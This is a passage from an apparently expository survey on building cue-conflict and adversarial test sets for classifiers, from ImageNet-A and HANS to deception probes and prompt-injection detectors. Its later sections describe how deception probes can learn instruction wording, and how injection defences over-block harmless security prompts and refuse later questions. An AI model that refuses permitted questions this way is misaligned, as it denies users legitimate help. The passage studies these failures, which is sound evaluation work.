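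The results with biased training data describe how a type of model learns, so they are of little use for judging a particular classifier that someone has already trained. A developer who wants to test such a classifier can use only the anti-biased test items. These made up between 13% and 21% of the test set in these four datasets, so the full test set has to be large.

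## Collecting the examples that current models get wrong

AFLite discards items whose labels a weak classifier can easily predict. A designer can instead run one or more strong models over the candidate pool, keep the items they get wrong, and have people check the labels. Like AFLite, this method, called selection by error, doesn't require the designer to name a cue, and the resulting set is always hard for the models used to select it. But models make mistakes for many reasons besides artifacts. Selection by error also concentrates wrong labels in the test set and puts the selecting models at a disadvantage when they are compared with others.

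### ImageNet-A

The best-known image set of this kind is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding pairs that are easy to confuse, and downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They kept a picture in the pool only if both models misclassified every crop and neither gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

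To keep a few common mistakes from dominating, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times. Then they hand-picked the clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the models' filter, to 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and to 80 after the hand selection. The full set, across all classes, has 7,500 images.

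Ordinary classifiers scored 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and DeiT-base, a larger model with a different architecture, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Scores have since risen, and *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports 71.28% for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text from the internet.

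After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several apparent failure modes. Classifiers seemed to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Wood, snow, and feeders would be cues in the sense used here, but the paper gives examples rather than counts, so we don't know how much of the set's difficulty comes from such cues.

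### Adversarial NLI

A fixed pool of examples may contain few that a good model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write new examples meant to fool the model. Each worker received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The worker saw the model's probabilities immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model erred, two other people checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. The test sets contain only errors that passed this check.

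Adversarial NLI was collected in three rounds. BERT was the adversary model in the first, and groups of RoBERTa models, which had also trained on the data from earlier rounds, were used in the second and third. Writers made an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in each of the others. The three test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items. The best overall score in the original study was 55.1%, from an XLNet model trained on Adversarial NLI and older datasets; guessing gives 33%. According to *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, most models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI still performed at chance on rounds two and three in 2021, although the largest DeBERTa models did better.

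Adversarial NLI removed some known artifacts. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three test sets, so the artifacts it had learned no longer helped. But a hypothesis-only model trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. The new writers had evidently left patterns of their own. On rounds two and three, a RoBERTa that saw the whole input scored only 43.3% and 43.0% after the same training, so access to the passage made almost no difference.

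An expert's annotations of 500 items from each round suggest that much of the difficulty was legitimate. More than half the items required outside facts or further reasoning, and in round one 38% involved numbers or quantities. An item that a model gets wrong because it requires arithmetic belongs in a hard benchmark, but it provides little evidence about whether the model relies on a cue.

### Why errors attract wrong labels

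Suppose a pool has 10,000 items with two possible labels, and 2% of the recorded labels are wrong. A model gives the true answer 95% of the time, whether or not the recorded label is right. It makes 490 errors on the 9,800 correctly labelled items. On the 200 mislabelled items, it gives the true answer 190 times, and each of those answers counts as an error. The set of collected errors therefore has 680 items, of which 190, or 28%, are mislabelled, so a perfect classifier would score 72% on it.

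If *e* is the share of wrong labels in the pool and *a* is the model's accuracy, the mislabelled share of the selected set is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The share of selected items with wrong labels grows as the model improves, because the model makes fewer real errors while the label errors remain. With the same pool, the share is half for a model that is 98% accurate and two-thirds for one that is 99% accurate.

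Relabelling greatly reduces the share of wrong labels. If checkers catch nine in ten of the wrong labels in the example and mistakenly reject 5% of the good items, 19 of the roughly 485 remaining items are mislabelled, or 4%. The figures from Adversarial NLI look similar. The model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.54% of all examples, but the checkers confirmed the label for only 9.52%, so about half of the apparent errors were not confirmed. The expert annotator later found only 3% to 4% of the checked items ambiguous or debatable.

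Checking the examples is harder when the model used to select them is very strong. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images in existing datasets that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions they tried. After an initial clean-up, 13,630 images remained. One of the researchers flagged 3,133 of these as ambiguous, and the team removed 2,280 after more annotators judged them. The final set has 10,980 images, and they estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong.

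Some items have no single correct label. AFLite tends to keep items on which annotators disagreed, and *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* found that this tendency grows with stronger adversaries. For ambiguous items, the paper suggests collecting more human answers and testing whether a model can predict the distribution of those answers.

### Why the selecting model does worse

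Even with perfect labels, a model scores zero on a set of its own errors. Suppose model A is 95% accurate, model B is 90% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. On A's errors, B scores 90% and A scores zero, although B makes twice as many mistakes overall. The ranking reverses on B's errors, where A scores 95% and B scores zero. Models similar to the one used to select the examples also tend to do badly, because they share many of its errors.

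Adversarial NLI shows this reversal in practice. The two models below had both trained on SNLI and MultiNLI only.

| | MultiNLI | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (written against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT on MultiNLI and much more accurate on the examples that BERT got wrong, but it is less accurate than BERT on both sets of examples that other RoBERTa models got wrong.

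*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets* tested the same effect on a larger scale, using AFLite with 18 models as adversaries. When the filter used a model's own pretrained version, that model usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. The weakest models had no room to fall. With the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI examples, although most had scored 80% to 90% on the full set. The scores were so close together and near chance that a few items could change the ranking, so some of the changes in rank were probably noise.

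Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that such a benchmark rewards new models for making different errors from the adversary. A new model can top the benchmark even if it makes just as many errors overall, because the test leaves out the items the adversary got right. They also object that selecting items by error can remove whole skills from a benchmark if the adversary has already mastered them, much as AFLite discards sound but easy items.

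### Several adversaries and held-out models

One remedy is to select examples with several models that differ from one another. Nie and colleagues used a group of RoBERTas in rounds two and three, and other RoBERTas still scored well below chance on the resulting examples. A more varied group would spread the penalty more evenly across models, but *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets* notes that this takes more resources and doesn't reduce the oversampling of items with low annotator agreement. It recommends evaluating many models and not using the adversary's score to measure difficulty.

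Designers can also check whether the items are hard for models that took no part in selecting them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies this check to language models that judge whether another model's answer to a harmful request is harmful. Safety researchers use such judges to count successful attacks. The study collected more than 6,000 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four judges. It then built a test set called JudgeStressTest by taking a subset of the data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers and keeping the 971 items on which at most one judge matched the human label.

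On each of these items, at least three of the four judges agree on the verdict opposite to the human label, because there are only two possible verdicts and at most one judge matches the label. The study nevertheless describes the items as causing substantial disagreement among the judges. The set mostly contains errors that the judges share, or cases where the judges and the human labellers apply different standards. The labellers were asked to mark an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work.

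For the leave-one-out check, the study held out each judge in turn and selected items using only the other three. The held-out judges' accuracy ranged from 51% to 59% on the full data, but fell to between 17% and 30% on items that all three others missed, and to between 34% and 45% on items that exactly one of the others got right. Scores below 50% on a two-way choice mean that the judges tend to make the same mistakes, which is good evidence that the items are also hard for judges that didn't select them. The check doesn't show whether a particular cue causes those mistakes, or which cue it would be.

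The low overall accuracy is also partly a selection effect. To save effort, people labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. Every harmless answer in the data is therefore one of StrongREJECT's errors, and judges that make similar errors will do badly on these answers. The data are directly relevant to how often a reported attack success is real, but a judge's accuracy on all answers could be considerably higher.

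The study also released ReliableBench, which makes the opposite selection, keeping the 41 types of harmful request on which the judges were most accurate. This raised their average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the study reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some of that gain would probably disappear on new answers, because the study used the same data to choose the request types and to measure the improvement.

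Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose reporting accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. If p(h) is the share of items at difficulty *h* in the original data and R(h) is a model's accuracy at that level, its overall accuracy is

R = Σ_h p(h) R(h).

Suppose a model gets 96% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right. If 90% of the original data are easy, it scores 90.4% on them. On a test that is half hard items it scores 68%, but anyone who knows the original proportions can reweight the two accuracies and recover the 90.4%. This works only if the test's hard items are a fair sample of all hard items in the original data. If they were chosen because the model under test got them wrong, its accuracy on them is zero and the reweighted score is 86.4%, which is too low.

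### How much of ImageNet-A is about size and position

These corrections make comparisons between models fairer, but they don't show why the models fail. In ImageNet-A, models may fail because the background is misleading, or because the object is small and a classifier that relies on objects being large and centred doesn't recognize it.

Taesiri and colleagues tested this by changing only how they framed each picture. Enlarging every ImageNet-A image and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Most of the gain probably comes from the zoom itself. Almost any change would correct a few predictions on a set made of one model's errors, but retraining ResNet-50 from scratch had reached only about 2%.

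They also tried 36 crops of each image and counted a success if any of them gave the right label. ResNet-50 succeeded on 55.68% of images, compared with 18% for 36 random guesses. This is a generous upper limit, because picking the right crop requires knowing the answer, and the 36 crops were the most helpful of 324. With all 324, random guessing among 200 classes succeeds too often for the measure to be very informative. The best crops tended to be in the middle. ResNet-50's success rate was about 25 points lower at the worst of the eight off-centre positions than at the centre. The gap was one to five points on ordinary ImageNet and two other sets.

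A model can gain on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognizing objects in unusual forms. But zooming in also removes background, including any misleading cues there. The same problem affects the experiments in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than in ImageNet, with more cluttered and unusual backgrounds. When they built ResNet-50 into a detector that first locates objects, accuracy rose from 3.91% to 10.23% at the same image resolution.

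They favour the background explanation, and some of their evidence supports it. They drew heat maps of the regions that most influenced a classifier's predictions on 100 ImageNet-A images. In about 70% of the misclassified images, the highlighted region didn't overlap the object. This suggests that the classifier was using the background, but it might have done so only because the object was too small to recognize. Separating the two explanations would require changing the background while keeping the object's size and position fixed. Framing seems to account for a substantial part of ImageNet-A's difficulty, but the share due to misleading cues is still unknown.

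### From an error to a named cue

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, start from the errors of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They propose a cue for each error and test whether the cue matters, steps that ImageNet-A lacks.

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
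2. They asked GPT-4o whether a misleading feature could explain each error and, if so, which feature. It proposed one for 1,717 questions. Human annotators reviewed these, corrected some of the proposed features, and accepted 194.
3. For each accepted question, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of scenes with the same correct answer, one including the suspected cue and one without it. For example, if an umbrella had led the model to call a sunny day rainy, both scenes would be sunny but only one would include an umbrella.
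4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that they matched.
5. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

This left 124 questions. Together with the ten synthetic pictures containing each cue, they form a benchmark of 1,364 items. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including those below, and used 1,240 randomly chosen questions from the source benchmarks for comparison.

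| | Original 124 questions | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o ties for last among the 15 models on the original questions, all of which it had previously got wrong, but it comes third on the synthetic pictures. Using new pictures with the same cue evidently removes most of the disadvantage GPT-4o had from being used to select the questions, even though it was also one of the three models in the final check.

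Every model scored below random guessing on the original questions, but these scores need careful interpretation. The questions were collected because models got them wrong, so a model can improve just by changing its answers. When Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4o about misleading features, its accuracy on these questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of random guessing. The warning also raised its score on the synthetic pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%, which is better evidence that it helped.

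The final check is also fairly easy to pass by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 70% with and without the cue, a test on ten pictures of each kind would still show a drop of 30 points or more about 11% of the time. With three models making independent errors, at least one would show such a drop about 29% of the time, so about 57 of the 194 candidates would pass by chance alone. Since 124 passed, many of the cues probably have an effect, but some may not. Retesting those 124 on new pictures would show which.

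The 124 confirmed cues make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. Cues may cause a larger share of the errors, because GPT-4o did the initial screening and may have missed cues it couldn't recognize. Still, a designer who selects examples by error should expect to discard most of them before reaching a set that tests for particular cues.

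## Writing new examples in which the cue and the label disagree

A designer can start with a suspected cue and write examples that test it, instead of working back from errors to a cue. The designer states which label a classifier that relies on the cue would predict, then writes examples for the cells of the two-by-two grid of cue and label that ordinary data leave nearly empty. If the suspected cue is negation as a sign of contradiction, for example, the test needs entailments that contain negation. "No guest is indoors" follows from "All the guests are out in the garden", but a classifier that relies on negation words will label the pair a contradiction.

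The writer usually knows the correct label from the way the example was made. The examples also don't have to be selected using a model, which avoids the disadvantage a model has when it is tested on a set of its own errors. But the designer needs a good guess about which cue the classifier relies on.

### Word overlap in HANS

The best-known test set of this kind is HANS, which served earlier as an independent check on AFLite and on training with biased data. McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that natural language inference models were judging entailment by word overlap. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words often does follow from it, and *SesameBERT* (2019) suggests that exceptions are too rare there to stop a model from learning the shortcut. HANS targets three versions of it:

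- The lexical overlap heuristic accepts any hypothesis built from the premise's words. It would infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- The subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. It would infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

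Templates can produce many such examples. A template fixes the grammar and leaves slots for nouns and verbs, so the one behind the doctor and actor example can also produce a sentence about a judge and a lawyer. The grammar determines the label, so nobody has to annotate each sentence. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it merges neutral with contradiction. Every hypothesis in HANS overlaps with its premise, so a classifier that predicts entailment from overlap alone labels every example entailment and scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of both labels.

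McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best. BERT did well on MultiNLI but poorly on HANS, and they concluded that the models' behaviour was consistent with the three heuristics. This cautious wording is appropriate because a model trained on few passives or "if" clauses might fail on those constructions even if it didn't rely on overlap, and because HANS scores vary between training runs of the same model.

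Most larger models now do much better. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For comparison, he also tested Gemma4-8B, a conventional language model, with three ways of answering, two of which appear in the table. The e-SNLI column gives three-label accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs.

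| Model | Parameters | e-SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 86.3% | 66.3% |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 93.7% | 89.3% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Clef-27B | 27 billion | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Gemma4-8B, answering with one letter | 8 billion | 68.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemma4-8B, answering in structured text | 8 billion | 85.3% | 54.0% |

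The smallest model behaved much as the 2019 hypothesis predicts. Its errors were concentrated in subsequence and constituent non-entailments, and its average confidence on HANS was 87.6%, although it was right only two-thirds of the time. The larger decision models mostly avoid these errors, but some may have trained on HANS, which has been public since 2019.

The Gemma4 rows are harder to explain by word overlap. Asking the same model for structured text instead of a single letter raised its accuracy on ordinary pairs by 17 points and lowered it on HANS by 27. Each score is based on only 150 to 300 items, but the differences are too large to be explained by sampling error. The requested answer format can evidently affect how much a model appears to rely on a cue.

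### Pictures of the cue without the object

Templates don't work for photographs, but a designer can search for real pictures with the missing combination of cue and label. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed that classifiers seemed to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of observation into a test set called Spurious ImageNet. Its pictures show a cue without the object that usually accompanies it.

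They looked for cues using a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found the main directions in which the network's evidence for that class varied among its training images. One direction for "hummingbird" represented the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. One person reviewed ten candidate directions for every class, which took about 13 hours in all, and a second person checked the results. This left 322 misleading features in 230 classes, including graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas and a jet of water for fireboats.

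For 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures each from OpenImages, a set of nine million photographs. They included a picture only if two people agreed that it showed the feature and not the object, and if at least two of four classifiers still predicted the object.

The score measures how well the classifier's probability for a class separates these pictures from ordinary test images of that class. It is an AUC, averaged over the 100 classes. A classifier that did not rely on bird feeders would give every image of a hummingbird a higher hummingbird probability than any image of feeders without birds, for an AUC of 1.

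The ResNet-50 used to find the cues scored 0.630. Conventional models trained only on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet did better, with 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.882 for VOLO-D5. ConvNeXt-L reached 0.910 when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The best score, 0.943, came from a ConvNeXt-L trained on the larger version alone.

That ResNet-50's low score could be partly a selection effect, because it was one of the four classifiers used to choose the pictures. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because another research group's robust ResNet-50, which wasn't used to choose them, scored almost as low, at 0.651.

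A more serious problem is that the 1,000-class ImageNet has no label for a bird feeder. A classifier limited to those classes cannot label a picture of an empty feeder correctly, and "hummingbird" may be a reasonable guess. The larger ImageNet includes bird feeders and eucalyptus as classes, which may be partly why training on it helps. The clearest errors are on pictures that do have a correct label. For some pictures of bees on a feeder, the classifiers chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is one of the 1,000 classes.

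### Which of two features a classifier learns

HANS and Spurious ImageNet each test cues that someone already suspected. A designer with dozens of possible cues and time to write examples for only a few would like to know which ones a classifier is likely to learn instead of the real task. A set of experiments from 2026, reported informally on an online forum without peer review, measured this directly.

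The design takes two features that each have two values, such as language (Spanish or English) and content (computer code or prose). A classifier trains on only two of the four combinations, for example Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y, so either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. It is then tested on the other two combinations. If it labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it has learned to recognize the language. If it gives the opposite answers, it has learned to recognize code.

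Ordinary collections rarely contain all four cells for an arbitrary pair of features, so the experimenters used language models to produce the passages. They used the same list of topics for both classes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a passage on each topic with the required values of both features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately against its definition. For a few mechanical features, such as writing in capitals, a short program altered the text. The experimenters matched the length of the passages in the test cells but not in the training cells.

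They studied 37 features. Some are surface marks, such as a planted emoji or "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Others concern style, such as formality, hedging or emotional tone, or content, such as whether a passage makes a false claim or gives harmful advice. The features form 666 pairs, of which 663 could fill all four cells. Each of these 663 pairs allows two ways of matching the features in training (for example, Spanish code against English prose, or English code against Spanish prose), which gives 1,326 contests.

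The main experiments compared two ways of making a classifier from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until it gives the right labels. A **probe** is a linear classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a passage, with the model's weights left unchanged. The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage.

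#### A single number for each feature

The outcome of a contest between features A and B is the average, over the two test cells, of the log-odds that the classifier gives to A's label over B's. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a value of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1.) The central finding is that this outcome, D, is roughly a difference between two numbers:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B),

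where s(A) is the *strength* of feature A. The strengths work like chess ratings. If language beats code by 5 and code beats hedging by 3, language should beat hedging by about 8, and no one needs to run that contest to predict the result.

To test the rule, the experimenters estimated the strengths from all pairs but one and used them to predict the outcome for the remaining pair. The predictions explained 74% of the variance in outcomes for fine-tuning and 85% for probes. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Differences in passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and differences in topic or paragraph layout only 50%.

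For probes, a short calculation shows why such a rule should hold. Suppose that each feature shifts a passage's average activations by a fixed vector. Feature A adds **u** for one value and subtracts it for the other, and feature B does the same with **v**. Measured from the overall average, the two training classes then lie at **u** + **v** and −(**u** + **v**), and a simple probe scores new passages along the line between them, in the direction **u** + **v**. A test passage in which the features conflict lies at **u** − **v**, so its score is

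(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|².

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further, and its margin is the difference between the squared lengths of **u** and **v**. If **u** has length 3 and **v** has length 2, the margin is 9 − 4 = 5 in favour of A. The margin doesn't depend on how well either feature matches the task the developer had in mind.

This account fits fine-tuning less well, since planted strings and other mechanical marks were much stronger under fine-tuning than the shift in average activations would suggest. Feature strengths under probing and fine-tuning were only moderately correlated (a rank correlation of 0.63), so a cue that is harmless for a probe may be a problem for a fine-tuned classifier.

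#### Weak features that matter for safety

Leetspeak and language, which affect the whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) and a writer's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained on lies that all happen to be emotional will therefore tend to learn to detect emotion instead of lying. One passage, written in a flat tone and false in every sentence, attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. The classifier still put it on the unemotional side, by a log-odds of 5.6.

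Making the weaker feature more blatant in this way moved fine-tuned classifiers by about 3.7 on average, enough to change the winner in many close contests but not in decisive ones. For probes, it changed the winner in only one of 663 contests between features. Telling the model in the prompt which feature to use usually helped fine-tuned classifiers but had little effect on probes. The safety features may also have ranked low partly because the model is small, since a small model may be poor at recognizing a false claim. With Qwen3.6-27B, all of the safety features grew stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all, though most stayed weak compared with the other features.

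The experimenters also added one of the missing cells to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. This removed the perfect correlation, and the classifier then handled the last missing cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7, and most of those failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours. A developer who adds one kind of cue-conflict example to the training data can't assume that the classifier will now handle the opposite kind correctly.

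The rule also has exceptions. A classifier fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to use mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned to use confidence. Assigning each feature a single strength can't explain both results. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave nearly every passage the same label.

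The experimenters designed the experiments and wrote the report themselves, but AI tools wrote the code for many of the experiments, and nobody reviewed that code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. Rankings for probes were almost identical in four other language models, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model, but those tests used passages from the same source.

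The strengths are most useful for deciding what to test first when building a stress set. In a classifier for lies or harmful advice, the language, format and tone of the training examples deserve testing before subtler cues. But the experiments use perfect correlations, which are rare in real training data, so they show which feature a classifier relies on when both predict the label equally well.

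### Instructions as a cue in deception probes

Developers of safety classifiers often create this kind of correlation themselves. Natural examples of a model deceiving its users are scarce, so developers record a model's activations after instructing it to be deceptive and again after instructing it to be honest. The wording of the instruction then separates the two classes at least as well as deception does.

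*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) measured how much this choice of instructions matters. The study trained many deception probes, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the dataset of true facts used as the model's responses, the tokens the probe read, and the layer that supplied the activations. It calculated how much of the variation in the probes' AUC on evaluation datasets was associated with each choice.

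The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the dataset and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The remaining 23.6% was unexplained. The instructions accounted for 71.0% in a second analysis. The responses consisted of true statements, so the probe evidently had to learn from the effect of the instruction rather than from any false statement in the text.

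These percentages show that the instructions largely determine whether a probe works, but not that a given probe relies on their wording. Different instruction pairs may instead produce different kinds of deception, and a probe trained on one kind may miss another. The percentages also depend on how widely the study varied each factor. For example, using five very different instruction pairs and five similar layers would make the instructions look important.

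A more direct test would fill the two missing cells, one with honest answers given despite an instruction to deceive and the other with deceptive answers given without one. A probe that flagged the honest answers but not the deceptive ones would be detecting the instruction.

### Harmless prompts that look suspicious

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model disregard its instructions. A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that screens incoming text and blocks any text it classifies as an attack, so a false alarm immediately blocks harmless text. Attacks often mention instructions, system prompts or hidden information, and so do harmless questions about computer security. The useful cue-conflict examples are therefore harmless prompts that contain suspicious vocabulary.

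For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) assembled 1,472 such examples. They took 872 from three public collections of instructions and conversations, choosing prompts by topic rather than by whether a detector had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 themselves in eight groups of 75, including security lessons, technical documentation and harmless role-play.

A detector is right to flag an attack that was mislabelled as harmless, so two people checked the labels of 200 prompts. One of the researchers judged 197 clearly harmless. A second annotator, who saw neither the researcher's labels nor the detectors' output, agreed on 199 of the 200. Shire and Kim report a label error rate of 0.5%, but that is how often the two annotators disagreed. Counting the three doubtful prompts as errors gives 1.5%, which is still far too low to explain the results.

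They trained three detectors on a separate set of attacks and harmless prompts. The simplest used weighted counts of words and word pairs. The other two were fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT and DeBERTa, two language models in the BERT family. The table gives the share of harmless prompts each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Suspicious prompts from public collections | Suspicious prompts written for the test |
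|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa did best on the ordinary test data, but it wrongly flagged almost a third of the suspicious prompts from public collections. A stricter cut-off would not solve this, because in one training run DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the suspicious prompts an attack probability above 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every cut-off for all three detectors, and none reduced false alarms on the public prompts to 10% while keeping F1 (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) at 0.95 or higher on the ordinary data.

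The word-count detector's learned weights partly explain this. Words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" raise the probability it assigns to an attack. It gave a probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that *resists* hijacking. Shire and Kim hypothesize that DistilBERT and DeBERTa rely on similar words, but these models' weights cannot be read in the same way.

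They also tried a fixed list of suspicious patterns, which flagged 22.9% of the 1,472 harmless prompts, and they conclude that the vocabulary itself contributes to over-blocking. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the same list caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data, so its patterns are a poor guide to what the trained detectors learned. As with a partial-input baseline, the result shows that a cue is present in the data but not whether another classifier uses it.

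All 1,472 prompts are harmless, so a detector that flags nothing would get a perfect score. Two general safety classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, flagged only 15.2% and 18.0% of the prompts, but they also caught fewer than half of the ordinary attacks. False-alarm rates on such a set are informative only alongside a detection rate. Shire and Kim stress that false-alarm rates also don't predict how often a detector would block harmless users, because that depends on how common security-related language is in the application.

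Some newer classifiers may have largely solved this problem. Delaunay's test of decision models included 50 harmless questions that contained words such as "password" and "override". Models with at least four billion parameters raised no false alarms on these questions and detected up to 95.2% of attacks. The questions differ from those in PIDS-Bench, and with only 50 of them the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, but even that would be far below the rates for DistilBERT and DeBERTa.

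### Two harmless questions in one prompt

The position of text in a prompt can also be a cue. Injected instructions usually come after legitimate text, so a model trained to resist them might learn to reject whatever comes later. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* by putting two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and recording how often a model refused each one.

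They added one of two defences, StruQ or SecAlign, to Llama 3 and Mistral, two openly available language models. Both defences train a model further on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. These are the refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
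| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The undefended models answered both questions nearly every time, so the difficulty of the second question can't explain the refusals. In another test with five questions per prompt, Mistral with StruQ was less likely to answer each question than the one before it. A question's position evidently has a large effect on whether the defended models answer it.

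Position is less clearly an artifact, because that depends on what the defence is for. StruQ trains a model to prioritise instructions in a designated part of the prompt over anything in the part reserved for data. Ignoring the second question would be correct if it came from a retrieved web page, but refusing it is a false alarm if the same user asked both questions, as Li, Yu and colleagues assume. The test would be more informative if it also varied the source of the second question.

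Their test of suspicious words gave less uniform results. They compared refusals on 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts with refusals on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words typical of attacks. The paper's text reports an increase of 40 to 50 percentage points for both defended models and separate detectors, but refusals rose that much for only two products, ProtectAIv2 (from 13.8% to 53.9%) and LakeraGuard (from 9.1% to 58.5%). The defended language models refused at most 16% of the prompts with suspicious words, and Mistral with SecAlign refused none.

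The two groups of prompts also differ in more than the suspicious words. When Li, Yu and colleagues removed those words from the 113 prompts, ProtectAIv2's false-alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, but LakeraGuard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%. Most of LakeraGuard's false alarms on these prompts must therefore have another cause. A third detector, from the company deepset, flagged 87.6% of the prompts with the words and 86.7% without them, so the words explain almost none of its false alarms.

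### Cues that nobody thought to write

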